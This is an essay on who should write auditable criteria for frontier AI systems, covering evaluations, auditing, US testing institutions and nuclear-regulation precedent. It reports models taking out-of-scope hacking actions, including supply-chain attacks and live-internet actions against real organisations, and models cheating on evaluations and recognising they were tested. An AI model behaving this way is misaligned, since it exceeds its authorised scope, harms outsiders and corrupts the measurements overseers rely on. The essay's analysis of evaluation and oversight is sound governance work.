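# Who should set the auditable criteria for frontier AI systems

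## From an evaluation finding to a criterion an auditor can check

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though each law that covers them defines them differently. In 2026 they include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which can write software, operate a computer and work towards a goal for hours without a person guiding each step. Developers, government institutes and independent research groups test such models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, often before release. These tests are called evaluations. An evaluation yields a finding, which is a result measured under stated conditions, such as the number of times a model did something dangerous in a given number of attempts.

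An evaluation finding creates no obligation until someone decides what it requires. If a model attacks the wrong computer in one of fifty test runs, someone has to decide whether that rate is too high, whether the test resembled real use, and what the developer must do in response. An auditable criterion puts those decisions in writing as a requirement precise enough that two competent auditors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about who should write such criteria and how many other roles the writer should hold. The American federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no power to make rules, while one draft American bill would have government license private verifiers, known as independent verification organizations.

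### The steps from finding to verdict

An evaluator first measures how the system behaves on a set of tasks. Someone then judges the risk by considering how much harm the behaviour could do outside the laboratory, how often it might occur there, and how much of it people should tolerate. Whoever makes that judgement can write a criterion, which contains either a number or a duty. The criterion needs a test procedure complete enough for a second laboratory to repeat the test and get a comparable result. An auditor compares the evidence with the criterion and gives a verdict. Finally, an authority enforces the verdict with a consequence such as a fine or a halt to deployment.

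It is easy to go from a measurement to its consequence without specifying how to decide whether the result meets the threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts the company's models by how dangerous their abilities are. One way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for its model Astra. By September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, after the model broke out of a web browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. The company took the cautious course and tightened its safeguards. But "many" is vague, so two auditors could study the same exploits, agree on every technical detail and still disagree about the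 level. The threshold guides OpenAI's own judgement, but an outsider could not use it to prove the company wrong.

### Five roles, and what happens when one body holds two

The criteria-setter decides what a system or developer must satisfy, including the limits. The evaluator measures what a system does or can do. The auditor judges whether the system or developer meets the criteria. When something goes wrong, an investigator establishes what happened and why. The enforcer can impose penalties or stop a deployment. A single organisation may do several of these jobs, and each combination creates a different conflict of interest.

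Some combinations of roles let a body judge its own work. A criteria-setter that also runs evaluations tends to write criteria around its existing tests, so flaws in those tests carry over into the criteria. A criteria-setter that also audits can leave the wording vague because it will resolve any ambiguity itself. An evaluator that also audits has to decide whether its own measurements are good enough to support the verdict.

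The problem is worse in an investigation, because the cause of an accident may be a lax criterion, a poor test or a careless audit, and a body responsible for any of these has a reason to look elsewhere. In 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. It found that in 10 of the runs a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, with 19 such actions in all. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, then investigated its own test. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, UK AISI said a possible contributing cause was that its prompt had not explained how the agents could and could not use the internet. The institute was candid about this gap, but readers still depend on its own account of what it did.

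Developers and witnesses will disclose less to evaluators and investigators who can fine or otherwise punish them. An enforcer that also sets criteria may prefer requirements whose violation is easy to prove in court over those that matter most for safety. It may also relax a limit to avoid a dispute with a large company. If it also conducts the audits, it commits itself to such a dispute every time it fails a company.

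Separate organisations do not guarantee independence either. METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report. METR says that it changed no conclusions because of the review, and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential material. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and it tells readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight". An evaluator's independence therefore depends on who controls its access to the model and its right to publish, as well as on who employs it.

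### What the writer of a criterion has to fix

Seven things have to be on paper before two auditors can be expected to agree:

- the system, including its tools and safeguards;
- the test conditions;
- the quantity to measure;
- the limit;
- the treatment of uncertainty;
- the evidence that the tester must keep;
- the decision rule that turns all this into pass or fail.

The criterion specifies the system first because "GPT-6 Astra" can mean the model alone or the model with cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI runs alongside it to block hacking. Customers use the filtered version, so a test with the filters off measures something different. Both results are useful, but a criterion that doesn't specify which test to use lets the developer submit whichever result is better.

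Test conditions can differ from what the tester intended, so the record has to describe the test as it ran. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a UK AISI exercise in which Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. A misconfigured router had let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. UK AISI disclosed this, and also that one Windows protection had been switched off for technical reasons. An auditor who had only the design document would have thought the models had done something harder than they did.

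METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case of a result that depends on how the measured quantity is defined. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model over a hundred coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and calculates its "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually scores cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data for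 several of the most informative long tasks.

Suppose a law capped the time horizon at 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass if cheating counted as failure and fail under either of the other two scoring rules. It would also fail under the first rule if the auditor had to use the upper end of the interval, 40 hours, instead of the central estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. That is a reasonable judgement of risk, but evidence can support such a judgement without being suitable for an auditable criterion.

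Borrowing another laboratory's definition may not help. UK AISI has also published cheating rates, which Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports as 12.6% of test runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI counts any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the goal, while METR's definition also covers exploiting bugs that no instruction mentions. The same run could therefore break a rule against "cheating" under METR's definition but not under UK AISI's.

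### A worked example: unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK AISI tested the model before its release in September 2026. The institute built simulated hacking exercises in which the model received a target, a list of the networks in scope and, in most cases, a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. Internet access appeared to be on by accident. The institute tested whether the model would attack anyone outside the listed networks, and in particular whether it would mount a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target gets from someone else. Other AI models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so no real system was harmed. UK AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers.

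Astra carried the attack through to its most severe stage in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives these figures to one decimal place; the institute's paper rounds them. Some runs reached their length limit while the model was still attempting the attack, so Souly and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds for this test.

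The attack rate changed with the wording of the instructions, so it would be a mistake to write "29.2%" into a rule as a fixed property of the model. In ten scenarios that had provoked the behaviour most often in early testing, Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs. After UK AISI added one sentence to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra attacked in 4 of 49. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the whole test produced 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%), and 2 in 500 with a more explicit scope. UK AISI made the simulation more realistic after early testing, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

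OpenAI's own test ranks the models the other way round. The company gave its models very hard hacking tasks and placed a tempting, vulnerable service nearby that was not an authorised target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden service 48.2% of the time and Astra never did. Both tests can be right, since a model can stay within its authorised scope in one test and leave it in another. But if a rule allowed a model to leave its scope in at most 10% of runs without specifying a test, Astra would pass OpenAI's test and fail UK AISI's, while GPT-5.6 Sol would do the reverse.

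The table sets out a criterion that does name its test. The criterion is invented, and so are the results discussed after it.

| Part | Invented criterion | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| System and tools | The release version of the model, with command line and internet tools, cyber classifiers off | A judgement: does the limit apply to the bare model or to the protected product? |
| Test conditions | 300 simulated scenarios that the developer has not seen, one run each, with an explicit statement of scope | Mostly technical |
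| Measured quantity | Share of runs with any action that affects a target outside the written scope; an automated reply never counts as permission | A judgement about what counts, then a technical question of how to detect it |
| Limit | 3% | A judgement about acceptable risk |
| Uncertainty | One-sided 95% upper confidence bound | The formula is technical, the 95% is a judgement |
| Evidence | Full transcripts, the configuration as it ran, every grading decision, every discarded run | Technical |
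| Decision rule | Pass if the bound is no higher than the limit; one attempt for each version of the model | Both |

Now suppose two later systems take this test. In 300 runs each, System A has no failures and System B has three. Their observed failure rates are 0% and 1%, but the true rates could be higher because luck affects the results. The upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. For System A, the auditor solves (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1.0%. For System B, the auditor finds the rate at which the chance of three or fewer failures in 300 runs is 5%, which is about 2.6%.

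System A passes under both a 3% limit and a 2% limit, while System B passes at 3% and fails at 2%. The verdict on System B changes only because the limit does, and further testing of the same 300 runs could not show which limit is right.

Once the criteria-setter has chosen a limit on the failure rate, statisticians can calculate how many runs a test needs and how often it would fail a system that deserves to pass. If no failures occur, it takes 99 runs to support a limit of 3% with 95% confidence, 149 for 2%, and almost 3,000 for 0.1%. A clean record from a short test may therefore prove very little. Zero failures in 50 runs, for example, leave the upper bound near 6%. With 300 runs and a limit of 2%, a system whose true failure rate is 1% would pass only about one time in five. Its developer needs a longer test but has an incentive to repeat the short one until the system passes. The decision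 rule in the table allows only one attempt because repetition makes it easier to pass by chance. A system whose true failure rate is exactly 3% has about a 2% chance of passing the 300-run test under the 3% limit, but about an 18% chance if the developer can run the test ten times and report only the best result.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. UK AISI ran each scenario five times, which is sensible for exploring behaviour, but runs of the same scenario are likely to resemble each other. So 300 runs from 60 scenarios would carry less information than 300 runs from 300 scenarios, and an auditor who applied the formula to the 60-scenario runs would probably report too low a bound.

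Statistics can't settle other entries in the table. Someone has to choose between 95% and 99% confidence, and at 99% System B's bound rises to about 3.3%, so it fails the 3% limit too. The stricter level better protects the public from a system that passes by luck, but it also fails more acceptable systems, and reasonable people will weigh these effects differently. Defining failure also requires a judgement. Souly and colleagues found that in the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission at least once in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. UK AISI still counted the attacks as unsanctioned. That seems right, given that the model sometimes noted that the message was automated, but a developer could contest it because it depends on what an AI agent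 owes to people outside the task.

UK AISI sought out situations likely to provoke the behaviour, as a good tester should, so the 3% figure is not an estimate of how often the model would attack outsiders in ordinary jobs. Whoever sets the criteria needs to judge how often such situations arise in real use, how much damage one attack would do, and what the public loses if a useful model comes late or not at all. Engineers can inform the first two judgements, but weighing all three is a political decision, because some people will bear the risk and others will get the benefit.

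### Outcome standards and process standards

The invented criterion is an outcome standard, which limits the result but lets the developer choose the method. A process standard sets out what a developer or auditor must do, whatever the result. For the same danger, it might require the developer to run at least 300 such scenarios before release, have an outside reviewer read every suspicious transcript, and state in every task prompt how the model may use the internet.

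Outcome standards are attractive because the public cares about whether the model attacks people, and a developer who finds a cheaper or better way to prevent attacks should be free to use it. But these standards are only as good as the measurement, and a frontier model may recognise that it is being tested. UK AISI calls this simulation awareness and considers it the main potential limitation of its results. Astra often reasoned in writing about whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes gave their artificiality as a reason for attacking, in which case the test overstates the danger. A test can also understate the danger, if a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looked for deception and sabotage in Astra, found that the model voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. According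 to OpenAI's system card, Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time for testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. An outcome standard based on such a rate would give a clear pass or fail whose meaning was doubtful.

Coverage is also narrow, because a limit on supply-chain attacks restrains only those attacks. Souly and colleagues targeted one very specific kind of bad behaviour and think it very unlikely that they have found all the others.

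An auditor can check a process standard without solving any of this. Two readers will agree on whether a prompt contains a sentence about internet use. UK AISI's live incident suggests that requiring such a sentence would be worthwhile, as does the drop from 26 attacks in 50 runs to 4 in 49 after a single sentence was added. But in those four remaining attacks, the model went outside its scope even though the tester had done what a sensible process standard would require. A company can complete every required step and still release a dangerous product, and steps written for this year's models may be pointless for next year's.

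For now, a criteria-setter has reason to use both outcome limits and process duties. Outcome limits suit behaviours that are plainly harmful and have a respected test, while process duties suit record-keeping, containment and the conduct of the tests themselves. Souly and colleagues lean the same way when they call for sandboxing (isolating the model from outside systems) and monitoring in addition to whatever good behaviour training can instil. The mix also affects who should set the criteria. Outcome limits require a body with deep technical knowledge and some authority to decide what risk is tolerable, but an experienced audit regulator could write many of the process duties now.

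### Who should develop the tests

Every outcome limit depends on a test that someone had to develop. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and collaborators elsewhere, compares four ways to organize this work.

A government institute such as UK AISI can develop the evaluation itself. This protects secrets and keeps the work independent of the developer, but it is expensive and does little to build expertise elsewhere. The institute can instead work with contracted specialists, which brings in rare skills but requires more coordination. Public bodies or AI companies can also fund third parties to work independently. More groups then try more ideas, but they duplicate some work, the funder has less control over quality, and the public has less power to hold anyone accountable. AI companies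 can also develop the evaluation themselves. They have the expertise and access, and it costs less, but they also have the most to gain from a test that makes them look good.

In the memo, Thurnherr and colleagues sort candidates in two stages, without naming one as best overall. They ask who is capable of developing a given evaluation, then who among them is suitable. Capability depends on knowledge of the danger and of testing methods, security clearances, money, and how much access to the model the method requires. Suitability depends on speed and independence. A conflict of interest does not rule a developer out if a public body could detect a bad evaluation, so they also ask how easily an outsider could verify the work and how long that would take. They are wary of third parties too, since an evaluator that relies on repeat business from AI companies has a motive to please them. One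 of their remedies is for a public body to broker the relationship and negotiate access on the evaluator's behalf.

They apply these grounds to three examples. They assign tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons to government institutes, because such tests may need classified information and deep access to the model. To study whether a model helps people use information that is already public, they would fund several third parties and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify. They propose the same for the misuse of models in cyberattacks, provided that the tester needs only ordinary outside access.

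UK AISI's test of Astra falls between these cases. The test was about cyberattacks, but the institute needed the model before release, with its classifiers off and its written reasoning fully visible. A grant-funded university group could have devised the scenarios, but it would have needed OpenAI's consent or a government's help to run them in that form. It would also have struggled to refine them, since the institute improved its simulation by studying how Astra responded to earlier versions.

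Thurnherr and colleagues write about tests, and they mention formulating assessment criteria only as one activity that developing a test can include. Most of the factors they consider (expertise, clearances, model access and cost) help to decide who can build a sound measurement of out-of-scope attacks, but not whether the limit should be 3% or 2%. Their discussion of incentives comes closest to helping with that choice. They conclude that publicly accountable government bodies should play a bigger part where preventing a harm matters a great deal and both companies and third parties have other interests at stake.

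## The United States: a federal testing centre without rule-making power

The United States has a public body that tests frontier models before release but has no say over what developers do with the results. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI.

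### What CAISI can measure and what it cannot require

No statute sets out CAISI's duties, so a commerce secretary can change them without a vote in Congress. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* lists the main duties as managing voluntary testing agreements with developers, evaluating foreign models and, in theory, coordinating other agencies on AI risks. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has made the centre industry's main contact in government for testing and best practice.

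CAISI gets access to models through its agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that CAISI can measure what the model can do without them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Few private evaluators could combine this access to models with classified testing and the help of experts from several agencies.

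But a developer that signs has promised only access. NIST expects the work to lead to "voluntary product improvements". CAISI can't make a company submit a model, repair a flaw, postpone a release or publish a result. As Transformer points out, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI's staff.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and prescribes national standards, as Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) recounts. CAISI does the equivalent of the crash tests for AI, but no federal body writes the standards. Methods for testing AI agents are also unsettled. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the news agency that older methods checked only the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, so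 an agent could make a huge mistake on the way and still get full marks.

Outsiders could read some of the centre's findings until June 2026, when the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Members of Congress asked for the reason in August, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had still not resumed publishing. The developers' own documents don't supply the missing findings. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none credited to CAISI. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found less or the companies didn't publicly credit it.

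The centre is also small. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer also counts half of a two-year federal loan, which brings the year's funds to about $15 million, and reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that CAISI needs more resources because the people it wants to hire can easily earn more in the private sector.

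Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a bill to write the centre into law at $20 million a year. The House science committee advanced it in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. Obernolte thinks the real need is closer to $100 million. His bill would make CAISI harder to sweep away, but it would leave developers as free to ignore its findings as they are now. (A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license private verifiers.)

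Legal protection matters because the centre's leaders have not lasted. In April the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that officials had only then realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and NIST's director has since run the centre as a stand-in. It is fair to ask about a previous job at a developer when someone will judge that developer and its rivals, but such a job has evidently not been a bar in itself, since CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

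### The executive order on review before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine certain models before release. Tom's Hardware reports that in May he declined to sign a draft providing for 90 days of access, and that the final order cut this to 30. One short section of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with the review.

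The process starts with a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefence. Officials choose a threshold, and a model that scores above it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone design a pathogen would fall outside the review.

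A developer may then ask whether its unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive the model, and may work with officials to choose those partners, which could include companies that run critical infrastructure. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public may wait much longer than 30 days, because general release usually comes after the partner phase.

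The section never mentions CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work and consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. CAISI, which has the testing agreements, therefore had no guaranteed part in the government's main programme for reviewing models, although later reports describe a role for it.

The threshold determines which models the government reviews, but nothing in the order sets criteria that a model must meet to pass the review. If the NSA found in the second week that a model could break into a typical hospital network, the reviewers would have no written rule for deciding whether to delay the release, limit which customers get it, warn the hospitals or do nothing.

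The order also does not specify what happens when the time for review runs out. It disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer could legally release its model on the thirty-first day whatever the reviewers thought, or on the first day without asking them. It is uncertain what officials would do next.

Agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. The White House then said that it would keep the framework secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* by Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant (De Mooy, 2026). De Mooy accepts that such reviews are reasonable and that officials should classify some technical detail. Publishing the test tasks would help hostile states and let developers train their models on the tasks. But she points out that export-control rules have for decades combined published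 thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, with secret assessment methods.

A secret criterion can be auditable in the narrow sense that two auditors with security clearance could apply it to the same evidence and agree. But a developer can't predict the verdict, and nobody outside government can check that officials hold every company to the same standard. This is a serious defect because the same administration has removed an official over his past at one of those companies.

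The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further weak points. Developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and the period may be too short to find the danger. The order also relies on existing budgets and leaves open what resources the benchmarking needs. If many companies take part, federal computers will hold a collection of sensitive model details worth stealing.

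### How the review of GPT-5.6 went

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came up for release before the framework was due, so officials improvised. Transformer reports that the administration delayed the model and then approved it, with CAISI only peripherally involved. De Mooy describes a two-week "gated rollout", in which only approved organisations could use the model, and says that officials worked without published criteria or timelines. She says roughly 100 organisations had approved access by early August. The government has not published how it chose them.

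Two weeks is well within the 30 days, so OpenAI had little reason to complain about the timing. But the government testers published no account of what they measured or found. They may have encountered the cheating that kept METR from getting a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol and found a way around it, or they may have missed it. Their approval therefore gives other evaluators nothing to check or build on.

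OpenAI cooperated voluntarily, but it had just seen the Commerce Department use an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models, which stayed offline for nineteen days. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence, and attributes the outcome to a contest among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The federal government therefore stopped a frontier model in 2026 by using a power meant for controlling exports, without any published criterion that Anthropic had failed to meet.

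De Mooy sets five questions for whatever process emerges: what criteria determine whether a model is covered; how long a review can last and what follows when it ends; who decides which organisations get early access; how a developer can contest a decision; and what officials will tell the public, and when. She proposes that a model go ahead by default when the review period expires, unless the government names a legal power for restricting it and explains why. She would also limit reviewers to a closed list of outcomes, from "proceed" to restriction, each with written reasons tied to published standards.

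The procedural proposals would reveal little that needs to stay secret. The government can disclose that it reviewed a model for 14 days and imposed two conditions without revealing how the model breaks into computer systems. But someone would still have to write the standards the reasons refer to. De Mooy wants the categories of dangerous capability and the standard of evidence made public. She warns against relying on the amount of computing power used in training, which developers know in advance, because later fine-tuning can make it irrelevant. She also thinks reviewing one model at a time misses risks that arise when many agents work together and share tools. Both points make the criteria harder to write, and the order assigns that job to officials whose expertise is in cyberattacks.

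### What the auditor in the White House accord would audit

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

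The companies promise four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and so will an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

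Under the accord, auditors check whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", and the company itself decides what is intended. A company could therefore pass every audit by setting undemanding targets. Suppose one company plans for staff to read every suspicious transcript within a week, and they take six days. Another plans for staff to do it within an hour, and they take two hours. An auditor who applied the accord literally would pass the first company and fault the second, even though the second would catch a rogue model days earlier.

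One commitment does concern results. The companies will ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Read strictly, this allows no incidents at all. An auditor might then count GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks in UK AISI's simulation as breaches, or might dismiss them because the test ran without the cyber classifiers and touched no real system. The accord does not settle which reading is correct. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that the accord neither specifies a testing method nor sets up a common, government-appointed auditor.

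The signatories promise to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices". The companies under audit will therefore write any criteria that come out of those meetings. They will presumably also choose and pay the auditors, and their own boards will enforce the findings. According to Associated Press, the administration has not explained how it will monitor any of this. The accord says that turning the steps into law may one day make sense.

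The most discussed objection concerns the auditor. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article for Fortune, argues that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise through audits of very different quality, and a firm might even assess controls it had helped to design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and outside review of the assessors' work. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if companies had to hire accredited assessors, but the accord's text does contain the gap she describes.

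Her remedies would mostly improve the auditor without settling what standard the auditor should apply, although she does say that assessors should use defined criteria. She mentions SOC 2, a common examination of how technology companies protect data. The company designs its own controls, but the auditor judges them against criteria published by the American accounting profession. The accord provides for controls and an auditor but has no such criteria. Writing them will be slow even with goodwill. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still hard to build evaluations that measure what the assessor wants to know.

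### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group coordinates federal policy but, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton chaired in Trump's first term, it does not write or enforce binding rules. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what role the government should play, which makes the report due at the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the group will also examine how companies report AI-related breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers.

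Clayton's colleagues in the group come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the officials first named to it works for the Commerce Department. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group will also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The group could recommend that an agency set criteria, but it has no mandate to write them itself.

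CAISI has meanwhile moved closer to the president. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that three of its senior officials would transfer to the White House and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

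Defenders of the move expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Their argument has some merit, because the advisers who decided about Anthropic's models in the summer largely bypassed CAISI. Critics fear that officials will weaken or suppress findings that embarrass the industry or the president. An informal reporting line makes such interference harder to detect, because if a report disappears, outsiders cannot tell whether a scientist withdrew it over an error or an adviser stopped it.

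### The precedent of the Atomic Energy Commission

Americans have worried before about an agency that promotes a dangerous technology while judging its safety. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging the new industry and licensing its reactors.

The tasks came into conflict within two years. In 1956 a group of power companies wanted to build the Fermi reactor, a novel design, on the shore of Lake Erie near Detroit. The commission's own advisory committee on reactor safety found that there was not enough information to be sure the plant could run there without endangering the public. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and at first withheld the committee's report. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and requiring it to publish its reports on power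 reactors. In 1966 part of the reactor's core melted, though without a serious release of radioactivity.

A dispute in the early 1970s over whether emergency cooling systems would work in an accident did most to discredit the arrangement. The commission held long hearings, at which scientists from its own laboratories testified to doubts that its leaders had played down. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 then abolished the commission and gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. Research and promotion went to an agency that Congress made part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

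| | Atomic Energy Commission, from 1954 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, from 1975 | Commerce Department and CAISI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promotes the industry | The commission | Other agencies, chiefly the Energy Department | The department, through other offices |
| Who sets safety criteria | The commission | The commission | No one with a legal duty to do so |
| Who can refuse permission | The commission, by denying a licence | The commission, by denying a licence | Not CAISI; the department can restrict exports |
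| How the tester gets information | Applicants must supply it | Applicants must supply it | Developers agree to supply it |
| Who pays | Congress | At first Congress, now mostly fees from licence holders | Congress |

The Commerce Department promotes the AI industry. Its International Trade Administration opened a National AI Center in San Francisco in March 2026 to help American AI companies sell abroad (Smith, 2026, *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*). By July the centre was also introducing these companies to federal agencies as customers, and the department's chief technology officer wants it to become an "evaluative office" for that purpose (MeriTalk, *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption*). A bad finding from CAISI about a model could prevent a sale that colleagues in the same department were trying to arrange.

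Still, the comparison is weaker for CAISI than for the Commerce Department as a whole. The Atomic Energy Commission could grant a licence that it should have refused, but CAISI grants no licences. The department's interest in promoting the industry could distort only CAISI's choice of tests and the wording and publication of its findings. Much of the known interference in 2026 also had other sources. The White House removed Burns, and the shutdown of Anthropic's models hurt one of the companies whose products the department is supposed to promote. Moving CAISI out of the department would separate it from the export promoters but leave it just as exposed to the president.

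Even the 1974 solution offers limited protection against that. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with fixed terms, and by statute the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause.

Congress's 1957 remedy may suit CAISI better than its 1974 division of the old commission. The safety committee that Congress strengthened in 1957 only gave advice, much as CAISI does, and the law made that advice harder to hide. Obernolte's bill would give CAISI a legal basis, and Congress could add a duty to publish, with exceptions for classified detail. The bill also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, and Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. Energy has national laboratories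 and supercomputers, but it also inherited the promotional half of the old commission, so it would be an odd choice for anyone who wants to keep promotion and testing apart.

There is a good argument for leaving CAISI in the Commerce Department. CAISI can't require companies to hand over their models, so it depends on their cooperation. Developers lend it versions with the safeguards removed because they expect useful advice and trust it to be discreet, and a department known for helping business may find it easier to earn that trust. If CAISI could punish companies for what it found, or published every embarrassing result, they might share less with it, and the government would know less about the most capable models.

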